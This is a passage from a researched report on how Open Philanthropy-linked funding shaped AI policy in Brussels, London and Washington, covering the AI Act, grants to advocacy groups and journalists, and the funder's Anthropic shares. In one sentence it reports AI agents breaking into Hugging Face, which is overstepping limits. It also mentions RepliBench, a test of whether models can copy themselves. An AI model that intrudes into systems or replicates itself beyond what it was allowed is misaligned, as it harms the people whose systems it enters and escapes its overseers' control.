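FLI got the principle it wanted but lost most of the enforcement. It had also opposed splitting general-purpose AI into classes with different burdens, which is roughly what the Act does. Microsoft had asked in October for a focus on the most capable models. So the Act's special treatment of the most powerful systems is poor evidence that FLI captured the legislation.

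The public record doesn't show who suggested 10²⁵, or whether anyone with Open Philanthropy money advised on it. To find out, researchers would need the negotiators' working drafts, Council meeting records and a list of where the early fellows worked in 2022 and 2023. Without these records, the case that Open Philanthropy shaped the Act is very weak.

### The 2025 Code of Practice

The Act left many details to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which involved about 1,000 participants (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The link to Open Philanthropy is much clearer here. The Commission's list of the 13 includes Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research center. Open Philanthropy had given GovAI $3 million and then $2.5 million,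 according to Good Ventures. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) lists another $2.8 million, awarded a month before the Commission published the Code.

An important part of the published Code suits people worried about catastrophe. Companies with the most powerful models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have more freedom to decide whether other risks, such as discrimination, are serious enough to count. Early drafts put large-scale discrimination on the mandatory list. Benifei and other lawmakers objected in March 2025 that the latest draft would make some of the required assessments voluntary, as Fortune reported.

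Anderljung's presence doesn't explain that change, since he and the other experts had also led the drafts that included discrimination. Company pressure fits the timing better. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The third draft, that March, dropped discrimination from the mandatory list. A company that wants fewer duties and an expert who worries mainly about catastrophe could both accept a shorter list.

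The companies also had better access to the process. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few American companies privileged access near the end. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl also complained to the EU's Ombudsman that consultancies helping with the Code had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). But the companies didn't get everything they wanted. Industry groups had called the third draft's outside risk assessments burdensome, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and the final Code kept them with exceptions.

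The newest accusation concerns the officials who will enforce these rules. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reports that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism and that the movement's view of risk is gaining influence there. Officials can hold that view without donor funding, so a critic would need to show who trained or funded them and what they then did differently.

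### Sunak's advisers and the Bletchley summit

The British government quickly came to put more emphasis on existential risk from AI in 2023. Its March policy paper on AI described existential risk only as "high impact, low probability." By September, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was mentioning existential risk in speeches, had set up an AI safety taskforce and was about to host an international summit. Politico reported that month that effective altruists and people sympathetic to them had helped bring about the change.

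The article named the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned of "God-like AI" and put money into Anthropic. It also named Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit and had urged effective altruists to seek jobs or secondments in government. Neither link depended on a grant from Open Philanthropy.

The taskforce's partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, and a project of the Alignment Research Center, which had received $1.5 million. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who joined the taskforce as a researcher, also had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of his doctoral students, was already advising the technology department and later became another of the EU Code's 13 experts.

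In Politico's account, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had the most direct access to government. Its main funder was Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, not Open Philanthropy. Its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was about to spend one day a week in the technology department. The center had also briefed Sunak's AI advisers on a paper exploring licensing, which it wrote with GovAI and staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. That collaboration gives some support to the fear that safety groups and companies were promoting the same rules.

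Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, called the focus on existential risk "a really dangerous distraction" from bias and privacy, and wanted the taskforce to hear more from people affected by AI. Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had doubts about lending staff from groups like his own to the government.

The government denied that effective altruism was driving its policy and said Clifford was not part of the core movement. Levine, replying for Open Philanthropy, said many of its grantees supported strong regulation over industry's objections. Whittlestone shared the worry about companies and had argued for more independent experts at the summit. She told Time that she was "somewhat skeptical" of companies' promises of great social benefits. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and effective altruist, said groups like his had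 petitioned the government for years. He told Politico he was not sure they had "gotten any better at it" but thought "the world's gotten worse."

Belfield's explanation is plausible. ChatGPT had appeared months earlier, and hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Company leaders could also speak to Sunak directly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed him in 2023 on whether AI was an existential threat and addressed Keir Starmer's cabinet the next year (New Statesman (2026)).

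The summit met at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, and concentrated on the most advanced systems, as O’Sullivan (2023) had expected in *AI Safety Summit*. Critics complained of a narrow guest list and a gloomy focus on hypothetical dangers. Gill recorded those complaints in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. The main practical result was a promise by AI companies to give governments early access to their models, with few details (Perrigo, 2023, *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*), and the summit produced no licensing law.

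Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to study extreme risks and, to a lesser extent, bias and misinformation. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped the work on social harms. The institute continued to work on loss of control, although Fortune (2025) wrote that it no longer appeared to be focusing on it. Later that year, the institute published RepliBench, which tests whether AI models can copy themselves.

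### Tracing the money in three capitals

The EU's register is the best of the three systems for finding out who funds a nonprofit. The Future Society had to name its main contributors there, which American nonprofits generally don't have to do publicly. But since 2021, organizations that call themselves non-commercial have not had to declare what they spend on lobbying. The Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings, and early in 2025 it extended this requirement from 400 officials to about 1,500 (Euronews, 2025). The largest gap in disclosure is still at the Council.

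American rules require more disclosure of spending. FLI's federal lobbying filings total about $450,000 through March 2026, according to Congress.wiki. Foundations also list their grants in tax returns, though money given through donor-advised funds is harder to trace.

Britain has the weakest disclosure rules. Its statutory register covers consultants who lobby for clients, but not organizations that employ their own lobbyists. Departments publish records of ministers' meetings, but think tanks and charities generally don't have to name their donors. Politico could trace Open Philanthropy's grants in London largely because Open Philanthropy chose to publish them.

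### The six questions in Brussels and London

Brussels provides the best evidence so far on openness. Opponents could read and contest several versions of the rules for general-purpose AI, although companies met officials far more often and negotiators reached the final deal in private. In London, the briefing to Sunak's advisers became public because Politico saw an internal memo.

FLI probably had some effect on the Act, since it asked for duties on general-purpose models before ChatGPT existed and lawmakers eventually adopted them. But its donors were not the ones at the center of the American dispute, and civil liberties groups also wanted the duties. Open Philanthropy's best-documented link to EU rules is GovAI's role in the Code, but nobody has shown which clauses would be different without it. There is no evidence that a donor dictated a conclusion in either city.

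The evidence on whether catastrophic risk crowded out present harms is mixed. Campaigners on the two issues helped each other get general-purpose models into the Act, but the Code later dropped discrimination from its mandatory list. In Britain, bias was a smaller part of the new institute's work from the start, and the institute dropped it in 2025, under a different government from the one Politico had described.

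## Grants to advocacy groups and journalists

Open Philanthropy also funded work that reaches lawmakers through the public, including a center that organized a well-known warning about human extinction from AI and a program that places reporters in newsrooms. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on the funder's AI governance grants, writes that public argument may be necessary but is only a small part of the job. He credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, including chip export controls and the EU's draft Code of Practice, to dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes."

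### The Center for AI Safety and the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety is a California nonprofit founded by Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) lists a $5.16 million grant in November 2022, when the funder described the center's work as technical research and field-building. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) lists another $1.43 million in February 2023, mainly for a fellowship for philosophers. The funder added $4.03 million in April, and its description of the center's work in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) now included "advocacy."

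The next month, the center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points out that Moskovitz signed it too. Open Philanthropy later wrote that its early commitment to AI safety had "contributed to increased awareness" of the risks, and cited the center's headlines as an example.

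So the funder wanted public attention and believed it had helped to get it. It is harder to say what would have happened without the grants. The statement was one sentence with a list of names, which cost very little to produce, and the signers had their own reasons for signing. But somebody had to approach them, and Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 percent of the center's funds, according to the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, writing in Techdirt in 2023. Another group might have done it instead. FLI, which had other backers, had already published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Weiss-Blatt notes that many who signed that letter did not believe AI threatened human existence and wanted to draw attention to other risks, so a long list of names can overstate how far the signers agree.

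Signing the statement also did not commit anyone to supporting a law. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chaired the House AI task force, signed it but later told Politico that fear of advanced models was not enough to base legislation on. He wanted to know "the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35* reported his doubts and disclosed in the same item that the center's political arm lobbies Congress. Since nobody expects an advocacy group to be neutral, this kind of disclosure is the main safeguard one can ask of it.

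In October 2023, five months after the statement, Open Philanthropy gave the center a $1.87 million "exit grant," enough for about a year of operations (*Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, 2023). That brought its grants to the center to about $12.5 million. A funder that saw the center as a way to promote its own views would have had little reason to stop funding it just after the center's greatest success. Until then, though, the center had the same reason as CSET to please a donor that supplied nearly all its money.

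### The lobbyists in Politico's 2024 article

American charities can do only limited lobbying, so some set up a separate organization for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund registered in September 2023. In February 2024, Politico reported on lobbying by the fund and another new group, the Center for AI Policy, calling them "AI doomsayers." Each had spent about $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023, and FLI had spent $500,000 since 2020, according to figures quoted in Technoskeptic's *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*. The blog complained that Politico had not said what AI companies spend on the other side. The complaint is fair because $100,000 a quarter pays for perhaps two or three experienced lobbyists.

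The Center for AI Policy proposed extensive regulation in a model bill, which its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described in a 2025 appeal for donations. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to pass private audits, and a small federal office could block a release if it found an audit unsatisfactory, a power very close to licensing. The bill would also make developers liable for catastrophes and set security rules for the largest data centers. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* also lists the AI Labeling Act, which would address a present harm by requiring labels on AI-generated content.

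The Action Fund's top lobbyist, Varun Krovi, described a softer approach in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. He said educating lawmakers builds trust "because you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill." The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, also educates lawmakers, which its chief lobbyist called "the primary thing that we do." Hall and Deardorff would call both efforts subsidies to busy legislators.

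Green-Lowe reported 406 congressional meetings in under two years. Three offices accepted his group's edits to their bills, he wrote, but none of those bills passed. He would not name the offices, so outsiders can't check what changed. He was startled by how many congressional staffers "had simply never heard" that AI could pose catastrophic risks. If he is right, years of better-funded work by fellows and think tanks had failed to reach much of Congress.

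The group spent $483,720 on lobbying from late 2023 to early 2025, all of it through its own staff, according to Legis1. The real total may be higher, because ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists outside lobbyists, one of them a former chief of staff to two congressmen, for what is probably the same organization under a slightly different name.

Green-Lowe wrote because the movement's usual donors had declined to keep his group going, and he expected to close it within 30 days unless he found new money. He thought these donors systematically spent too much on research and too little on advocacy. They may instead have judged his group ineffective. In either case, donors willing to spend whatever it took to get AI laws passed would probably not have let the group that asked for those laws most openly run out of money.

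### Paying for reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and pays them while they work at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and The Guardian. Cillian Crosson, a co-founder of Talos, the Brussels fellowship, started it in 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended $575,000 for the fellowship and its parent organization's running costs, under a program for building "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction." It made this grant in September 2023 and later raised it to $999,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy became Tarbell's largest donor. FLI and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

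Tarbell fellows get ten weeks of training, a week-long meeting near San Francisco and a nine-month newsroom placement. The 2026 fellowship pays $60,000 to $80,000, and up to $110,000 for experienced journalists, according to Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*. The program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell also makes small reporting grants and publishes an AI newsletter, *Transformer*.

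Tarbell wants to change what journalists think about AI as well as how much they know about it. In a fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center (2025) listed reasons why newsrooms fail to cover AI urgently enough, including money and journalists' skepticism that AI could transform society within 20 years or endanger it on a large scale. Tarbell attributed this skepticism mainly to journalists not having studied the evidence. Its critics would say that some of these journalists had studied the evidence and found it weak.

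Tarbell says it never directs coverage and selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." Editors at the host outlet supervise the fellows' work. Tarbell accepts no anonymous gifts above $10,000, according to its fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Its newsletter, Transformer, has stricter rules. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) acknowledges that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, but says that funders neither choose nor review stories. Staff may not own shares in the companies they cover. The document also discloses that the editors think transformative AI may be close and could pose risks to society.

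These rules protect individual stories better than they protect the choice of subject. The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But many of its examples concern present harms, such as chatbots that might encourage eating disorders, deepfakes, biased models and data centers' energy use. The Examiner also didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may have covered similar subjects. Tarbell's fundraising page highlights 12 stories, and only one, a Time article on engineered pandemics, has a headline about mass death. Others cover child safety, gambling software and a British weapons contract. Tarbell chose these stories to attract donors, so they may not be typical, but they aren't what one would expect from a campaign about extinction alone.

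Tarbell also took money from people its fellows might interview. On its fundraising page, the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn praised the fellows' accuracy and critical questions, said several had contacted him for articles, and recommended a $10,000 donation. In September 2026, Tarbell returned everything it had raised through that site, for an unrelated reason.

### OpenAI's subpoenas and its complaint to NBC

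In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it and asked about their funding. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind organizations that had taken his side, and that subpoenas were normal in a lawsuit. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups, said Musk had nothing to do with its work. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics, since it had also demanded his messages about a California AI safety bill.

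Kwon's question was reasonable for a party to a lawsuit to ask, at least about groups that had intervened in the case. The demand for messages about the bill is harder to defend on those grounds. Answering a subpoena is also expensive for a small nonprofit, even one with nothing to hide.

That autumn, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported on the legal campaign. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell took money from FLI, one of the nonprofits in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. Crosson said it was "telling" that OpenAI attacked the reporting's funding instead of its findings. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

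Both had a point. Nobody has shown that the story was wrong, and OpenAI's complaint doesn't bear on whether it was true. But readers should have known from the start that a group in the story helped pay for the fellowship, and Tarbell's safeguards did not ensure that they did. Naina Bajekal, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving and former executive editor of Time, said the funder has "no involvement in coverage decisions." Tani thought that the fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic, but that editors "may want to think twice" about reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. His outlet, Semafor, had taken a fellow and ended the arrangement after several weeks.

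### Weiss-Blatt's count of the money

Weiss-Blatt has spent years mapping the organizations that work on existential risk from AI. In December 2023 she estimated their funding since 2014 at half a billion dollars, based on public donation databases and the websites of effective altruist groups. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and some came from FTX's charitable fund and two smaller funds. She left out money for work on present harms, including those to privacy and fairness.

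Her later total of more than $1 billion depends on one gift, the $665 million in cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin donated to FLI in 2021. In a post on X, preserved in *Test Information Space*, she explained that two existing summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had omitted this gift. Adding it brought them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The gift makes up 43 to 57 percent of the new totals, and none of it came from Moskovitz.

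The addition also mixes grants that funders had made to organizations, which the original summaries counted, with money that one organization received. That organization may spend Buterin's gift over many years or pass it on to others. The gift is evidence of what the movement can afford, but weak evidence of how much it has spent on persuasion. It also contradicts Weiss-Blatt's statement in 2023 that Musk had provided nearly 90 percent of FLI's funds.

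She counts hundreds of organizations and repeats that figure in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. The organizations include university laboratories and blogs as well as campaign groups. *Map of AI Safety v2*, a separate map made by people in the field, sorts its entries into 16 categories. Only one is advocacy, and the others include podcasts, forecasting and empirical research.

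Her totals don't separate technical research from advocacy, so they don't show the cost of a publicity campaign. Coefficient Giving's figures offer a rough guide for one funder. Technical safety research made up about 27 percent of its AI commitments in 2024 and 45 percent in 2025.

### Did the money manufacture public distrust?

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, used Weiss-Blatt's research in November 2025 to argue that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had taught them to. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for the American result.

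Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but posed "some unprecedented risks," a view "shared by leaders across the political spectrum." The spokesperson was defending the funder's motives and didn't answer Sacks's claim about public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, came closer when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about.

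Earlier polling also counts against Sacks. His figures match a 2024 Ipsos survey. When Ipsos asked a similar question in a survey published in January 2022, 78 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks. The gap was therefore almost as large before ChatGPT, the extinction statement and the first Tarbell fellows. American opinion of AI then became slightly more favorable while the donors' spending grew. Open Philanthropy had funded AI work since 2015, but the publicity that Sacks had in mind came after the 2022 survey.

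The Pew Research Center's surveys give him a little more support. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and the two open letters appeared during those months. But ChatGPT had also just reached the public, and one of the most-read stories in the history of the *New York Times* described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a columnist to leave his wife. If donations were driving concern, it would probably have kept rising, but it was still at about 50 percent in 2025, after two more years of grants.

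A better test would compare people who saw the campaigns with similar people who did not. A large British study came close by trying out different warnings about AI. The study's extinction message largely failed, according to *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a commentary hostile to AI safety campaigners. Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, as listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, also describes "human extinction" narratives as having "failed to resonate with the public." If she is right, Sacks can't use her map to show that those narratives turned Americans against AI.

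Public opinion may have changed since. In a 2026 Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The concern therefore extends well beyond a few enthusiasts, but people can agree that a danger exists when a pollster asks and rarely think of it otherwise, so the poll doesn't show that extinction is their main worry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that safety groups had also begun using social media influencers by then, so their publicity may have reached more people than it did in 2023. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also giving loud warnings, and one poll can't show how much each of these influenced opinion.

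Weiss-Blatt offers several explanations for the alarm about AI in 2023 that don't involve donor money. People pay more attention to threats than to good news, and have grown up with films about murderous machines. A Guardian writer said that his paper's article on AI's worst outcomes had five times as many readers as its article on the best ones. News organizations had a commercial reason to run such stories before anyone offered them reporters free of charge.

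AI companies may also have contributed to the talk of catastrophe. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that they fill public debate with future risks to avoid regulation of their current products. That fits poorly with Sacks's account, in which talk of catastrophe hurts the industry. According to UnHerd, the companies also pay influencers up to $600,000 to promote their products, so the public hears paid promotion of AI as well as paid warnings about it.

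### The September 2026 attacks

Sacks's charge became a broader campaign in September 2026, after Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned loudly about advanced AI. Forlini reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Republicans can easily attack the movement because 70 percent of respondents to its 2024 survey leaned left.

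The administration feared losing ground to China, and it also feared that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies had lifted. Those are serious objections to a slowdown, but they would apply equally if no effective altruist had ever made a grant. Forlini reported that opponents of regulation were using effective altruism to discredit wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety led to laws. The attacks don't seem to have worked, since hostility to AI appeared to grow after they began.

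Writing in the conservative press, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organizations that warn about AI. Such a financial tie would matter to the charge of commercial motives, but it wouldn't make the warnings false.

### Public argument and the six questions

Public campaigns are the most open form of influence. The extinction statement was public, and Sacks and many others disputed it, but nobody outside the government could respond to RAND's drafts before Biden signed the order. Open Philanthropy published its grants and Tarbell named its donors, but the first readers of NBC's story were not told about the funding.

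There is no sign that Open Philanthropy dictated a reporter's story or the wording of the statement. The grants probably did help the Center for AI Safety get the risk of extinction onto front pages. They have had much less effect on American law, since the bills that Green-Lowe's group edited all failed and even a congressman who signed the statement wasn't ready to legislate.

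## Financial ties between the funder and AI companies

Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic in 2021, when his foundation, Open Philanthropy, was already funding AI policy work, and moved them to charity in 2025. Until then, he could have profited if the policies it funded raised the value of his shares. Several people who worked for Open Philanthropy or ran groups it supported have held positions at OpenAI or Anthropic.

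### The ties, and which of them have ended

Politico listed most of these ties in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Several have ended since then.

| Tie | Began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company | 2016 | Asana went public in 2020 |
| Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million | 2017 | Ended |
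| Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board | 2017 | Ended in 2021 |
| Moskovitz invested in Anthropic | 2021 | He moved the shares to his charity in 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board | By 2023 | Ended in May 2024 |
| Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, joined the trust that appoints Anthropic directors | September 2023 | Ended in December 2023 |
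| Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | Before Anthropic existed | Continues, and he now works there too |

Nobody has produced evidence that Altman's investment and the grant to OpenAI a year later were an exchange of favors, though the timing could suggest one. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine told Politico that the grant was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment," so the funder had no shares to profit from. It did have a voice in the company through Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). In 2023, the former Facebook executive Adam D'Angelo was a director of both OpenAI and Asana.

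The ties to Anthropic were closer. Karnofsky had once been the roommate of Dario Amodei, the chief executive and Daniela's brother. Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy in 2023, and by February 2025 Anthropic had hired him. He went on to lead a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

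Muehlhauser worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants while he was one of Anthropic's four directors. Levine said Muehlhauser held no financial interest in the company. That answers a charge of personal profit, but as a director he also had a legal duty to Anthropic while he was helping decide which groups got money to study how governments should regulate it.

Matheny's position was awkward because he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust while RAND staff were helping to draft the 2023 executive order, which put reporting duties on Anthropic and its competitors. The trust exists to protect Anthropic's stated mission of developing AI responsibly. It can appoint a majority of the directors, although the founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). RAND said it had reviewed the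 appointment for conflicts and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee." It has also said that he personally had no part in the order. He stepped down from the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

Another grantee, the think tank CNAS, has since gained a connection to Anthropic through the trust. Its head, Richard Fontaine, became a trustee in June 2025. Trustees hold no shares in the company, so the concern is again about loyalty more than profit.

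### What the Anthropic shares are worth

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The amount he invested is not public. In 2023 he told Politico that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work," and that he had invested for the same reason he gave money away, to address the safety of powerful AI. In 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, he transferred the stake, worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

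Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The next day, with the shares at around $85, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An Associated Press article carried by KQED, *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, used a figure of $1.5 trillion. The figures probably differ because some estimates count only issued shares, while others add shares that employees and investors have a right to receive.

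The charity's stake at the listing has no public valuation, but it can be roughly estimated. The result depends mostly on when in 2025 the $500 million estimate was made. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. At that valuation, $500 million was about 0.8 percent of the company, which would be worth about $9 billion at the $1.1 trillion listing valuation. By February 2026 the valuation had reached $380 billion. If the estimate used a valuation closer to that, the stake was only 0.13 percent of the company and would be worth about $1.4 billion at the listing.

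Both results are somewhat too high, because Anthropic issued new shares in later funding rounds, which shrank each earlier investor's percentage. They also don't account for any shares the charity may have sold. Even so, the stake is probably worth well over $1 billion.

Filings don't narrow the range much. A company going public in the United States generally has to disclose the shareholdings of only its directors, top executives and holders of more than 5 percent, and this stake is far below that. The latest tax figures in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* are for 2024, before the transfer, and show total assets of $7.94 billion. At the top of the range, the shares would be worth more than that. It isn't clear whether they went to Good Ventures, but a private foundation has to list its investments in its tax return, so a return for 2025 could settle who holds them.

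FTX was once a much larger investor in Anthropic, with $500 million in the company. That tie ended after FTX collapsed, when its stake was sold for $884 million to help repay customers.

### What the transfer removed and what it left

Before 2025, Moskovitz had only promised to give away his profits from Anthropic, and he could have changed his mind and kept them. He has since given the shares to charity. American law doesn't let a charity hand its assets back to a donor for his own use, so a rise in Anthropic's shares no longer makes him richer.

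Based on the range above, a 10 percent rise in Anthropic's share price would still add between $140 million and $900 million to the charity's assets. By comparison, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI work in all of 2025. Its staff don't receive the gains, but people who run programs usually want larger budgets, and the groups they fund want their grants renewed. A policy researcher might therefore hesitate to recommend a rule that would cut Anthropic's value by a third. That hesitation could be entirely public-spirited, since the same shares might pay for vaccines and mosquito nets.

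Much of the money appears likely to go to global health. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to global health programs from 2026 through 2028, and that they expect considerably more funding from Good Ventures and other donors in the coming years. Reid does not link this to Anthropic, and gives Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to spend faster as the main reason for the increase. Whatever the source of the money, the plan is evidence against the claim that the fortune is devoted mainly to lobbying on AI.

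Berger, the chief executive, told Smith that Coefficient Giving doesn't have "the same personal stakes" as others in the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. But its grantees can end up judging one of the two companies. After AI agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two groups to analyze the breach. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. A harsh report on OpenAI could have helped Anthropic and so raised the value of the charity's shares. OpenAI chose Redwood anyway, presumably because few other groups could do the work. There is no sign that Redwood slanted its findings.

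The exposure could also hurt the field, because safety groups could lose their funding if AI companies crashed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely AI companies are to lose 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are heavily exposed to such a fall. One person Chen consulted cited an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's model, Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether the lost funding would matter, since safety groups might also have less dangerous AI to worry about.

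### Giving the shares to a malaria charity

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI or biosecurity, and could receive shares in return. In October 2026, it adopted a rule that it will normally donate shares from future investments of this kind at once to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. The foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to keep the funder's AI policy work "credibly independent," so that neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies.

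This is a better remedy than moving shares from a donor to the donor's own foundation, because a mosquito net charity has no say in AI policy. But the rule covers only shares that Coefficient Giving receives from now on, and the announcement does not mention the Anthropic stake, which Moskovitz bought himself. If a small holding in a start-up could make the funder's policy work look less independent, a holding worth more than $1 billion in a leading AI company surely could too. Moskovitz's charity could give those shares away, or sell them and buy a broad index fund.

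Even the new rule leaves a small loophole. Coefficient Giving has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years and made its largest-ever grant to it in August 2026. Suppose it plans to give the foundation $100 million in a future year, and the foundation then receives $40 million from donated shares. If Coefficient Giving cuts its grant to $60 million, it has $40 million more to spend on AI policy or anything else. It could avoid this by still making its planned grants in full.

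### The founders' promises

The wealth of Anthropic's founders is a far larger potential source of money. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company, though according to the company's filing the pledges are voluntary and not legally binding. Quiroz-Gutierrez values their combined holdings at about $142 billion, so the pledges come to roughly $114 billion, about 14 times Good Ventures' assets in 2024. Anthropic has also pledged 5 percent of its own shares.

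Nobody knows how much of this money will go to groups that study or campaign on AI. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, predicts that organizations whose work makes Anthropic look responsible will do well and that groups that want to halt AI development will do badly. Recipients could face more pressure than Moskovitz's stake has created, because some of these donors still work at Anthropic. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

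Anthropic's revised policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that its employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Those nonprofits have very different rules:

- METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions.
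- Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety has no published policy on donations from employees of the leading companies.

METR's rule seems the best of these for a group that judges companies. It costs the group some income, but without it an Anthropic manager could one day donate to the people grading the company's safety claims.

### Does licensing protect large companies?

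The charge of commercial interest also depends on a policy that would have made the shares more valuable, and licensing is the one usually cited. Raji told Politico that only some companies could cope with licensing. Levine replied that it would burden the richest developers and give start-ups an advantage.

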